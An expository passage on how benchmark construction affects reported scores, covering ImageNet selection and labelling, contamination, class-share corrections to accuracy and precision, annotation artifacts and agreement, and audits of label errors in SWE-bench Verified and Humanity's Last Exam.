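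Shirali and Hardt's explanation is that the people who filtered ImageNet could see the photographs. If they tended to accept clear, typical views of a cougar and reject odd ones, the accepted photographs would look more alike than photographs of cougars in general. A caption contains much less information than an image. If the caption alone decides, then among images with the same caption the selected ones are a fair sample:

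p(image | caption, selected) = p(image | caption)

If the person deciding also sees the image, this equation no longer has to hold.

They supported the explanation in three ways. First, they compared versions of the new ImageNet test set by Recht and colleagues that differ in selection frequency, the fraction of annotators who accepted each image. The version with an average of 0.93 had less variety within classes than the version with 0.73, and was more like the original ImageNet. Next, they examined the original captions, which other researchers had recovered for about a third of ImageNet's images. Some fitted their class so poorly that, on average, 200 or more other categories fitted better, so the caption alone could not explain why those images were chosen. Finally, they searched LAION for the captions closest to the recovered ones, and the images they found were more varied than ImageNet's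 in almost 70% of classes.

The comparison is imperfect because the images had some influence on the selection. LAION's makers had already used CLIP to discard images that did not match their text. Shirali and Hardt also used CLIP to measure variety and difficulty, and they acknowledge that CLIP may have an advantage on LAIONet. Accuracy still fell by 10 to 15 points when they used a different language model, instead of CLIP, to compare the captions.

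A datasheet should say whether the people or programs that filtered a benchmark saw the items, and how many had to agree to keep an item. A reader who knows that a test kept only photographs nearly all annotators accepted can expect lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Shirali and Hardt advise makers who want variety to select images by a short text description instead of by looking at them, though then nobody may check whether the object is actually in the picture.

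### Contamination

A clean split keeps test data from inflating a score only if the model has learned from nothing except the training set. Many models are now *pretrained* on a much larger collection, which may contain the test set. Of the 34 papers surveyed in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, 22 pretrained models on the tobacco archive or on data derived from it. Three of the models that the auditors retrained had also been pretrained on a collection that includes the benchmark's test pages. The auditors removed duplicates from the test set but did not measure how much this earlier exposure had helped.

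The problem can be worse for language models, because the questions and the answers may both be on the web. Readers then need to know when each question was first written, when it became public and when the model's training data ends. The model cannot have seen a question written after its training data ends, but it may have seen one that became public before then.

A benchmark's release date is not enough to establish whether a model could have seen its questions in training. A new benchmark built from old exams may be full of material that has been online for years. Cleaned-up versions of earlier benchmarks have the same problem. SimpleQA Verified came out in 2025, but Haas and colleagues built it from questions that OpenAI had published in late 2024. A model whose training data ends between the two releases could have seen many of its questions.

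Dates can rule out contamination, but showing that it happened requires searching the training data for the test items. Whoever runs this overlap check should record which data they searched, what counted as a match and how many known matches the method found. A search for identical text would miss a reworded or translated question, just as image fingerprints miss a second scan of the same page. Benchmark makers often cannot run the search because they do not have the developer's training data, but they can always supply the dates.

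If each question has its own date, users can compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff. A sharp drop on the later questions is a reason to suspect contamination but does not prove it, because those questions may be harder or may concern events the model had no chance to learn about.

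## Label selection and class distribution

A benchmark's makers choose the possible answers, or classes, and how many items belong to each. Either choice can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. Readers can correct for the number of items per class with simple arithmetic, but only if the makers publish the necessary figures and the items in each class are typical of it.

### Choosing the categories

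ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, which groups nouns that share a meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that "whippet" sits below "dog". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which describes the 1,000-class competition, gives the main rule that no category may be an ancestor of another, so the list can include "whippet" or "dog" but not both. The organisers drew categories at random, then removed obscure ones by hand. They later dropped others, such as "New Zealand beach", because it was hard to mark where in the image the object was.

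ImageNet's final list of classes has 118 breeds of dog and three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Hardt and Recht find the reason for the exact choice "not entirely clear". With so few classes of person, a high ImageNet score is almost no evidence that a model can tell what kind of person is in a photograph. There can also be gaps within a category. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), ecologists checked the 269 classes of wild animal and found that both the definitions and the images were strongly biased towards the United States.

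The mix of categories affects comparisons too. ImageNet has 590 classes of objects and 410 of animals. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people to do the full task and compared them with the models of the day. Across all classes, the best person beat the best model by about two percentage points. On objects alone the lead was about four points, because people made more of their mistakes on animals, especially dogs. Shankar and colleagues advise reporting dogs, other animals and objects separately.

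WordNet's hierarchy also doesn't guarantee that the categories exclude one another. "Tusker" means any animal with visible tusks, so an African elephant can belong to both classes, though neither is an ancestor of the other. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) points out pairs that are essentially duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook". If the images of two classes are indistinguishable, a model can only guess between them. With 1,000 equal classes, each such pair lowers the highest expected accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point.

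### One label for an image that fits several

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the dataset's classes, but each has one official label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2020) examines how that label was chosen and how it affects scores.

ImageNet's candidate images came from web searches for each category's name, its synonyms and the same words combined with the parent category, such as "whippet dog". The searches were also run in several languages. Each image's proposed label was the category whose search had returned it. Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw a grid of images with a definition of that category and ticked every image that contained the object, under instructions to ignore anything else in the scene. Images stayed in the dataset if a convincing majority of workers ticked them. The workers never chose between labels and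 did not know what the other classes were, so the label of an image showing both a desk and a laptop depended on which search had found it.

Tsipras and colleagues wanted to know which label people would give an image if they could choose. They took 10,000 images, ten per class, from the validation set, which researchers normally use as ImageNet's test set. Nobody can keep 1,000 categories in mind, so they first made a shortlist of labels for each image. They pooled the official label with the top five guesses from each of ten models, which gave about 14 labels per image. For each label, nine annotators answered ImageNet's original yes-or-no question of whether the image contained that object. Labels that enough annotators accepted went on the shortlist, which usually had fewer than five.

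In the second stage, nine annotators saw all the shortlisted labels at once. They picked one label for each distinct object and identified the main object, and both choices were decided by majority vote. Images whose official label had clearly beaten the alternatives were left out of this stage.

Of the 10,000 images, 2,156 contained objects from at least two classes. When only the official label counted as correct, every model's accuracy was roughly 10 points lower on these images than overall. The gap almost disappeared when the label of any object in the image counted, so the scoring rule caused most of the apparent weakness.

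The rule can also make models look better than they are. In 650 of the 2,156 images, most annotators thought the main object was something other than the official label. Models still predicted the official label much more often than they would by picking one of the objects at random. For example, the class "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, contains many photographs in which the military uniform is more prominent. A model can do well on them by learning that ImageNet usually labels such scenes by the helmet, but this would not help it identify the main object in photographs from other sources.

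Annotators' answers also depended on how the question was asked. When shown one label at a time, they accepted another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the images. They accepted far fewer labels when they saw the options side by side. The study was limited because its shortlists depended on ten models' predictions and its annotators were not experts on subjects such as the 24 kinds of terrier.

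If the single-label rule lowers a model's accuracy by 10 points on 21.6% of the images, the model's overall score falls by about two points. Shankar and colleagues found a much larger effect with a more generous rule. Three trained people judged each of the 182,597 distinct predictions that 72 models had made on about 40,000 images, and counted a prediction as correct if it was a reasonable label. They accepted synonyms, overlapping classes such as "tusker", and ambiguous cases such as a shore that could belong to a lake or a sea. By this measure, the median model gained 8.9 points over its single-label accuracy.

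ImageNet's organisers tried to deal with the problem by allowing five guesses per image, but this made the scoring too lenient. A model that recognises a turtle can guess all five of ImageNet's turtle classes and is certain to be marked correct. Five-guess accuracy was a median of 7.4 percentage points higher than the accuracy Shankar and colleagues found by checking each prediction.

The share of images with several valid labels is uncertain because it depends on what the annotators look for. It was 14.9% in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, 18.2% for Shankar and colleagues, 21.6% for Tsipras and colleagues, and 33.3% in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), the most recent and thorough study. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every object they could find, but tiny objects made the labels depend on how hard each person looked. The annotators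 were then asked to label the objects that stand out at first sight. Volkov and colleagues think the first instruction explains their higher figure.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) puts the share of images with more than one valid label at about 16% for ImageNet's original test images and 48% for the new ones that Recht and colleagues collected. The two figures come from different relabelling projects, so some of the difference may be due to the instructions given to labellers. If much of the difference is real, single-label scores on the two sets are not directly comparable.

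Among the 72 models that Shankar and colleagues tested, accepting several labels changed the ranking very little. Most comparisons at the time were between models trained on ImageNet's own labels. Volkov and colleagues included newer models that were not, and the new labels raised their scores much more than those of ImageNet-trained models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 91%. SigLIP2-g, a model that matches images to text, went from slightly behind the ImageNet-trained EfficientNetV2 (86.7% against 87.1%) to slightly ahead (89.0% against 88.2%). The new labels also correct plain mistakes, so not all of this difference comes from the single-label rule. But unlike a general model, a model trained on ImageNet has had a chance to learn which of several valid labels the dataset uses.

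Counting any valid label as correct makes crowded images easier to classify. Volkov and colleagues therefore also cropped the images so that each crop contained one labelled object. The models they tested scored 10 to 14 points lower on these crops than on whole images, partly because the crops removed some of the surroundings.

A datasheet should give the source of the category list, the rule for choosing from it, and any categories the makers considered and dropped. It should also record where each item's proposed label came from, whether annotators saw the alternatives, and how the makers chose a label when several fit. If the makers know the other valid labels, they should publish them so users can score a model against either the chosen label or all the valid ones.

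### Class shares and the overall score

A model's overall accuracy is an average of its accuracy on each class, weighted by how common the class is in the test:

accuracy = Σ (share of class k × accuracy on class k)

A model's overall accuracy is the sum, over all classes, of its accuracy on each class multiplied by that class's share of the benchmark. If the items in each class stay the same, the class accuracies depend only on the model, but the benchmark's makers often choose the shares. Deng (2009), the original ImageNet paper, aimed for 500 to 1,000 images per category, regardless of how often people see the object.

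Suppose a diagnostic model correctly classifies 95% of people without a disease (the negatives) and 60% of people with it (the positives). If half of the people in the test set have the disease, the model's accuracy is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95% = 77.5%. If 10% have it, the accuracy is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 95% = 91.5%, which is 14 points higher even though the model is the same.

By contrast, *precision*, the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, falls as the condition becomes rarer. Among 10,000 people of whom 1,000 are sick, the model correctly flags 600 sick people and wrongly flags 450 healthy ones, so its precision is 600 / 1,050, or about 57%. If only 100 of the 10,000 are sick, it flags 60 of them along with 495 healthy people, and precision falls to about 11%.

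| Share of positives | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "negative" | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.5% | 50% | 92.3% |
| 10% | 91.5% | 90% | 57.1% |
| 1% | 94.7% | 99% | 10.8% |

When 1% of people have the disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is more accurate than the model but useless. Random guessing can also score high accuracy. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) calculates the expected accuracy of guessing each class as often as it occurs, which is the sum of the squared class shares. This is 10% for ten equal classes, 50% for two equal classes, and 82% for two classes in a ratio of nine to one. An accuracy of 85% is therefore far better than guessing with ten equal classes, but only three percentage points better with the nine-to-one ratio.

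With two classes, precision depends on the share of examples that are positive (p), the share of positives that the model flags (the *hit rate*, h) and the share of negatives that it flags (the *false-alarm rate*, f).

precision = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Benchmarks often contain a much higher share of positives than real-world data. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026) describes a test for spotting power-line damage in drone photographs, in which 37.9% of the items show a defect, while reported rates on real lines are ten to a hundred times lower. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) takes a spam filter tested on equal numbers of spam and legitimate text messages and recalculates its precision for traffic with 5% spam. Precision is then 86.4%, so about one flagged message in seven is legitimate. The same hit and false-alarm rates imply a precision of about 99% on the balanced test.

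### Correcting for different class shares

Anyone who wants to make this kind of correction needs four things:

- the number of test items in each class;
- whether the makers imposed the balance, and if so how;
- the natural frequency of each class, if anyone knows it, with the place and period it refers to;
- the model's results on each class separately.

The benchmark's makers can supply the first three, but the last has to come from whoever scores the model. If there are more than two classes, a precision figure also requires a table of which classes the model confuses with which.

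The number of examples in each class limits how precisely we can estimate the error rates. Suppose the disease test was evaluated on 500 healthy and 500 sick people. By the standard-error formula, the false-alarm rate of 5% is uncertain by about 1.9 points either way. If 1% of the people tested are sick, precision could be anywhere from 8% to 16%, even ignoring uncertainty in the hit rate.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, could check the correction against the truth, which is rarely possible. They studied a program that detects economic announcements by flagging times when the price of US stock-index futures moves sharply within two minutes, and official calendars show whether there was an announcement. They ran the program on three sets of candidate times. There was an announcement at every time taken from the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, on 82% of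 the first Fridays of the month, when jobs figures usually come out, and on 10.5% of the mid-month working days, when inflation figures might come out.

The program's precision was 100% on the first set, 91% on the second and 18.3% on the third. The formula predicts 17.7% for the third set, whereas averaging the first two gives 95.5%. This check slightly favours the formula, because Huang and colleagues used the third set's own hit rate of about 66%. With the average hit rate from the other two sets, about 79%, the formula would have predicted roughly 20%, which is still close.

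Huang and colleagues calculated the false-alarm rate from the program's rule. They could not have measured it on the Federal Reserve's calendar, which has no false candidates. On a test made up almost entirely of positives, nearly any model gets high precision, and the results show very little about false alarms.

Often nobody knows how common a class is where the model will be used. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes two main ways to estimate each class's share from unlabelled data. One uses the error rates from the test. The disease model flags 60% of sick people and 5% of healthy people, so if it flags 10.5% of a new group, the share of sick people p must satisfy 0.60p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.105, which makes p 10%. The other, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at the shares, adjusts the model's predicted probabilities to fit, recalculates the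 shares from those probabilities, and repeats.

When a class is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can make the first method's estimate badly wrong. If 1% of people are sick, the disease model flags 5.55% of everyone. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of the true 5% would give an estimate that 2.8% are sick, and assuming 6% would give a negative number.

It is safer to calculate precision for a range of plausible positive-class shares and report those shares, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends for systems that detect fraudulent interactions. One example system in the paper stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 0.1% of harmless interactions. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, 47.4% of the system's interventions are justified. If one in 100 is, the same formula gives about 90%.

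### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that only the proportions of the classes, P(Y), differ between the two settings, and that the distribution of items within each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. Statisticians call this *prior probability shift* or *label shift*. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that this assumption allows hit and false-alarm rates measured in one setting to carry over to another. According to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), it can hold when a disease becomes more common but looks the same in each patient, or when researchers include extra cases of a rare class to balance their data. In the second situation, the extra cases have to be typical of their class.

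The correction can work on a test set and then fall short in use, as one satellite service shows. The Internal Waves Service runs a model over radar images to find internal waves, which travel below the ocean's surface, and experts check the images it flags. About one image in 20 contains such a wave. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version of the model had a precision of 99.6% on a balanced test and 92.7% on a test with 5% positives. The hit rate was 82.7% on both, and the formula exactly reproduces the difference in precision.

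They then put the model into service, and over five weeks in July and August 2026 experts judged 41,906 images. Precision was 79.4% and the hit rate was 66.9%. The class distribution cannot explain the shortfall. Waves appeared in 18.6% of these images, which would have raised precision to about 98% at the test's error rates. The false-alarm rate works out at about 4%, compared with 0.34% on the test.

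Some of this probably comes from how the service picks images for review. It favours images that the model scores highly, so the queue is likely to contain an unusual number of convincing false alarms. But even before launch, on images that experts verified shortly after the researchers fixed their test data, the false-alarm rate was 1%, about three times the test figure, and precision at 5% positives was 81.0%.

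Hate speech is a clearer case of failure, because the way researchers find rare examples changes what the examples are like. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro et al., 2024) studied Nigerian Twitter, where only 0.16% of a random sample of about 30,000 tweets were hateful. To get enough training examples, the researchers followed the usual practice of searching for tweets with particular words, including 89 associated with hate. A third of the tweets found this way were hateful, but only 7.5% of those hateful tweets lacked the search words, compared with 93.8% of the hateful tweets in the random sample.

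A hit rate measured on the first group would therefore be a poor guide to the second. The researchers scored models by *average precision*, which summarises precision over all the thresholds at which a model could flag a tweet. Average precision was 83–90% on test sets rich in hateful tweets and 34% on the random sample. Rarity alone would lower this figure, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to differences between the groups. The random sample also had only about 50 hateful tweets, which makes its score imprecise.

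*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern more widely in a random sample of 240,000 tweets from a single day, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Average precision was 9.4% on this sample and 40% on existing academic datasets. Hateful tweets made up 0.7% of the sample on average, and their targets differed from those in the academic data, with political hate usually more common in the sample. The non-hateful tweets differed too, and about a third of the 50 tweets that the best model for each language or country rated most hateful were offensive but not hateful. Models did better where the targets in academic datasets matched those on Twitter more closely (a correlation of 0.76), although that comparison rests on only 12 languages and countries.

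A datasheet that listed only the number of hateful and harmless tweets would encourage readers to apply the formula to data it does not fit. The dataset's makers also need to say how they found the tweets in each class and publish any list of search words they used.

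## Annotation: instructions, annotators, agreement and errors

Two research groups could collect the same items and sort them into the same classes, but still end up with different benchmarks because different people labelled the items under different instructions. A record of the annotation helps readers judge whether other people would have given the same labels, and how many labels are likely to be wrong. It should cover:

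- the instructions and examples that annotators saw;
- who the annotators were, and how the makers chose and paid them;
- how many people answered each item, and how often they agreed;
- the rule that turned several answers into one label;
- any later checks for errors.

### Instructions and examples

Instructions matter most when annotators write the items themselves. SNLI, a 2015 benchmark, tests whether a model can identify what follows from a sentence. Its makers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write three sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one possibly true, and one definitely false. The model receives the caption and one of these sentences and must classify the sentence as one of the three kinds.

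Labelling the new sentences should be impossible without the caption. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the new sentences alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar benchmark with more varied sources, the classifier scored 52–54%, against about 35% for the most common label.

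The classifier worked because the annotators had habits in how they wrote the sentences. They often made a sentence false by adding "nobody" or "never", and made one true by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For sentences that might be true, they tended to add a reason or an adjective.

Gururangan and colleagues then retrained three of the best models of the time. The strongest scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, 93.4% on the items that the classifier had got right without the caption, and 72.7% on the rest. Some of that gap reflects valid inference, because "animal" does follow from "dog", but the 86.5% score still overstated how well the model could compare two sentences.

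They suspected that the instructions were partly to blame. SNLI's guidelines gave the example of two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence. "Animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most characteristic of true sentences in the finished data.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, investigated the same idea in 14 other benchmarks, most of them for question answering and none for text inference. For each benchmark, they identified the most common phrase pattern in the examples shown to annotators and counted how often it appeared in the finished data. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the collected items. In the part of MC-TACO that covers how long events last, all three examples and 87.6% of the test questions used the phrase "how long".

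"How long" may simply be the natural way to ask about duration, so Parmar and colleagues had graduate students write duration questions with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For another benchmark, the figures for "what is the name" were 32% and 8%. Only ten people took part, but the differences are large, and this is the most direct evidence that examples cause the patterns.

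The effect on scores depended on the training data. A model trained only on the DROP questions that fit its pattern, such as "how many yards", scored 75.7 on test questions of that kind and 31.8 on the others. When trained on all the DROP questions, it scored 76.0 and 78.9, so it no longer did worse on the others. Across the other benchmarks that Parmar and colleagues tested, models trained on everything usually did worse on questions outside the pattern. The average drop was 2.6% for the larger version of T5 and 10.4% for the larger version of BART, both language models of that period.

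Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could still guess labels from the new sentence alone when a language model had written it. A classifier trained on one language model's sentences worked much better on other language models' sentences than on SNLI's, which suggests that the models write in similar ways. A datasheet for such a benchmark should therefore name the model and give the prompt.

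Researchers are still trying to stop models from relying on SNLI's patterns. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight in training to the items that a model can solve without the caption. "Not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were still the strongest clues to a false sentence. The method raised accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points, but SNLI's test set has the same patterns as its training set, so it is a poor measure of the benefit.

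Published instructions let readers search a benchmark for phrases copied from the examples in those instructions. Without the instructions, readers cannot tell whether a pattern comes from the task or from the guidelines, and they may not know what the labels mean, as the auditors of RVL-CDIP found. Parmar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to show each annotator a different random set of examples and to look for repeated patterns during data collection.

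### Annotators, votes and agreement

*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021), a set of recommendations for dataset makers, advises assessing the annotators' ability, having domain experts validate the instructions, and checking a statistically significant sample of the finished labels. If makers record how they did each of these, readers can judge whether the annotators were able to give the right answer. Records of pay also help readers judge the annotators' incentives, since a fixed fee per item rewards speed and a prize for difficult questions rewards difficulty, whether or not the answers are right.

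A unanimous vote is stronger evidence for a label when more annotators answer each item. If 30% of qualified people would reject a label, three annotators will still all accept it 34% of the time (0.7³), and five will all accept it 17% of the time. So a benchmark with three answers per item can contain many unanimous labels that a substantial share of qualified people would reject.

Makers often report agreement as the percentage of items on which two annotators gave the same label. That figure can be high by luck, especially if one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

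κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce. For example, two radiologists might each read the same 100 X-rays for a collapsed lung:

| | Radiologist B: collapsed | Radiologist B: not collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist A: collapsed** | 5 | 5 |
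| **Radiologist A: not collapsed** | 5 | 85 |

Two radiologists agree on 90 of 100 X-rays. Each labels 10% of the X-rays "collapsed", so if they answered at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Although they agree on 90% of the X-rays overall, when one radiologist reports a collapsed lung, the other confirms it only half the time.

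If each radiologist had found the condition in half the X-rays and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Because kappa depends strongly on how common each label is, benchmark makers should publish the table of counts alongside it. Related measures, such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, handle more than two annotators.

High agreement does not mean that the labels are correct, because annotators who follow the same bad guideline will make the same mistakes. It also doesn't rule out shortcuts. SNLI's method was designed to produce labels that annotators would agree on, but the labels were still easy to guess without the caption.

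### Label errors in ten older test sets

Researchers have long known that training data contains wrong labels, but they often assumed that test labels were right. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a model's predictions to flag the most doubtful ones. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged item, or each item in a sample for the two largest datasets. They could choose the official label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the official label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it.

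On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong, which gives an error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten test sets. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles. It was 5.8% for ImageNet's validation images.

These are lower bounds because the workers only saw flagged items. Experts then reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, about half of them unflagged, and spent an average of 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five. They judged 16% of the unflagged images to be wrongly labelled, which would put ImageNet's overall error rate near 20%.

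Experts and workers found almost the same share of errors among the flagged images (41.4% and 42.2%) but differed on how to correct them. Workers accepted the model's suggested label for 24.7% of the images, and experts for only 17.7%. Experts were more likely to say that neither the original nor the suggested label fitted. Readers could not tell which group had done the work from a datasheet that listed only "human annotators".

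The experts initially agreed on 77% of the images and settled the rest by discussion. In the end they kept the official label for about 72% of the images, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their final answers imply a chance agreement of about 54%, which gives a kappa of only about 0.5, by a rough estimate.

The ranking of 34 ImageNet models hardly changed when Northcutt and colleagues corrected the wrong labels that had a clear alternative and dropped the items that did not. But when they tested the models only on the 1,428 images with corrected labels, the order almost reversed. NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, the smallest of its family, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if such images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%. They think that larger models learn the systematic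 errors in a dataset's labels, which raises their scores but makes them worse at the real task.

The way they found these images probably exaggerates the reversal. ResNet-50 flagged the ImageNet images, and each corrected label came from its predictions. That favoured ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to second, and probably similar models too. It is safer to conclude that a few per cent of label errors rarely reverse a clear difference between models, but can change which ranks higher when they are a point or less apart.

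### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a benchmark for language models, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model must change the code to fix each bug, and the scoring program then runs tests, hidden from the model, that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. The benchmark is unfair if the tests require something missing from the bug report. In one task, the model had to produce a warning message with the developers' exact wording, which they had settled on only in a discussion that the model could not read.

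OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and SWE-bench's original creators screened the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI's engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks and used them as an entrance test for annotators. Then 93 Python developers rated 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the bug report was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings and removed any task that was rated 2 or 3 or had another major problem.

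This rule removes most bad tasks but also many good ones. If developers judge independently and each wrongly objects to 10% of good tasks, letting any one of them reject a task discards 27% of the good ones, while a majority vote discards about 3%. If each developer also overlooks 30% of bad tasks, the strict rule keeps about 3% of them and a majority vote keeps 22%. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably too strict, but preferred to have fewer tasks that it could trust.

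The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the filter removed 68.3% in all. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Part of the increase came from the new set's larger share of quick fixes. But models also did better among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the filter had removed impossible tasks.

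The benchmark became a standard measure of coding ability, and the best score reached 80.9% by early 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that either required a detail of the developers' fix, such as the name of a new function, or checked for features missing from the task description.

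The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard, and nobody audited the rest of the benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve fairly, a model without inside knowledge could score at most 83.6%, which was not far above the best score at the time.

Some models did have prior information about the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning identified from memory the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to put questions about each task to GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified*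 page.

The original screening was thorough, and OpenAI published the rating instructions and every annotation, but many flawed tasks still got through. In 2024, the developers had to imagine which correct solutions a test might reject, whereas in 2026 the reviewers could start with tasks that a strong model kept failing. Anyone who says that humans have verified a benchmark should therefore report when the checking was done, how many people checked each item, and what evidence the checkers had.

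### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI. They introduced it because language models had scored above 90% on older tests such as MMLU, according to their *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI reports that nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool.

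The makers of Humanity's Last Exam chose questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. This filter keeps difficult questions, but also those with a wrong reference answer, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose people submit 10,000 questions, 3% have a wrong reference answer, and models correctly answer 80% of the others. The filter leaves 1,940 good questions and nearly all of the 300 faulty ones, which raises the error rate from 3% to about 13%. Careful reviewers could catch these errors, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

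Scale AI says that the makers removed errors that the public had reported through a bug bounty, replaced some questions that were easy to look up, and found that models scored about the same on the final version. Later audits still found many problems:

- FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research, checked 321 chemistry and biology questions with its literature-search program and outside experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.
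- *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions that required several steps of reasoning. In 16 of them, the reference answer was wrong or physically impossible. With so few questions, the true rate for questions of this kind could be anywhere from about 9% to 23%.
- *HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed the whole exam. It confirmed 668 questions as correct and repaired 1,143, which leaves 689 of the 2,500 neither confirmed nor repaired. Its definition of a flaw is broad and includes ambiguous wording and explanations that do not match the answer.

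Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on *HLE-Verified* than on the original exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the wording or reference answer had been wrong. The repairs relied on two independent experts and a final expert decision, but also on consistency checks by models. The gain could be slightly too large if those checks shifted the repaired answers towards answers that models tend to give.

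Wrong reference answers mattered little when HLE first appeared and the best models scored below 10%, but they matter much more now that the best models answer most of the questions. If 16% of the reference answers were wrong, a perfect model would score about 84%.

The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, replaced the original with it in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 64%. The announcement gives no error rate for the new set, and readers can't tell from the scores how much difference the refinement made, because the makers may have changed the mix of questions as well as the answers.

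The mix of questions affects the scores. HLE-Diamond is split evenly between reasoning and knowledge questions. Both models scored 78% on reasoning, but Claude scored 58% on knowledge and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%. If three quarters of the questions had tested reasoning, Claude's lead would have been two points instead of four. A record of the refinement would need to state how many questions the makers removed, corrected and replaced, and the reason for each change.

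### When disagreement is not an error

Calculating an error rate means assuming that each item has one correct answer. Many items do not, and critics of single labels argue that counting the minority's answers as mistakes discards information about the task. These audits support that argument. Only 49% of the ImageNet labels that Northcutt and colleagues counted as errors had a clear replacement. For the rest, workers thought that both labels fitted or that neither did, or they could not agree. In IMDB, a set of film reviews that models classify as positive or negative, workers reached no majority on 76% of the supposed errors. A fifth of the HLE answers that FutureHouse checked were also open to interpretation.

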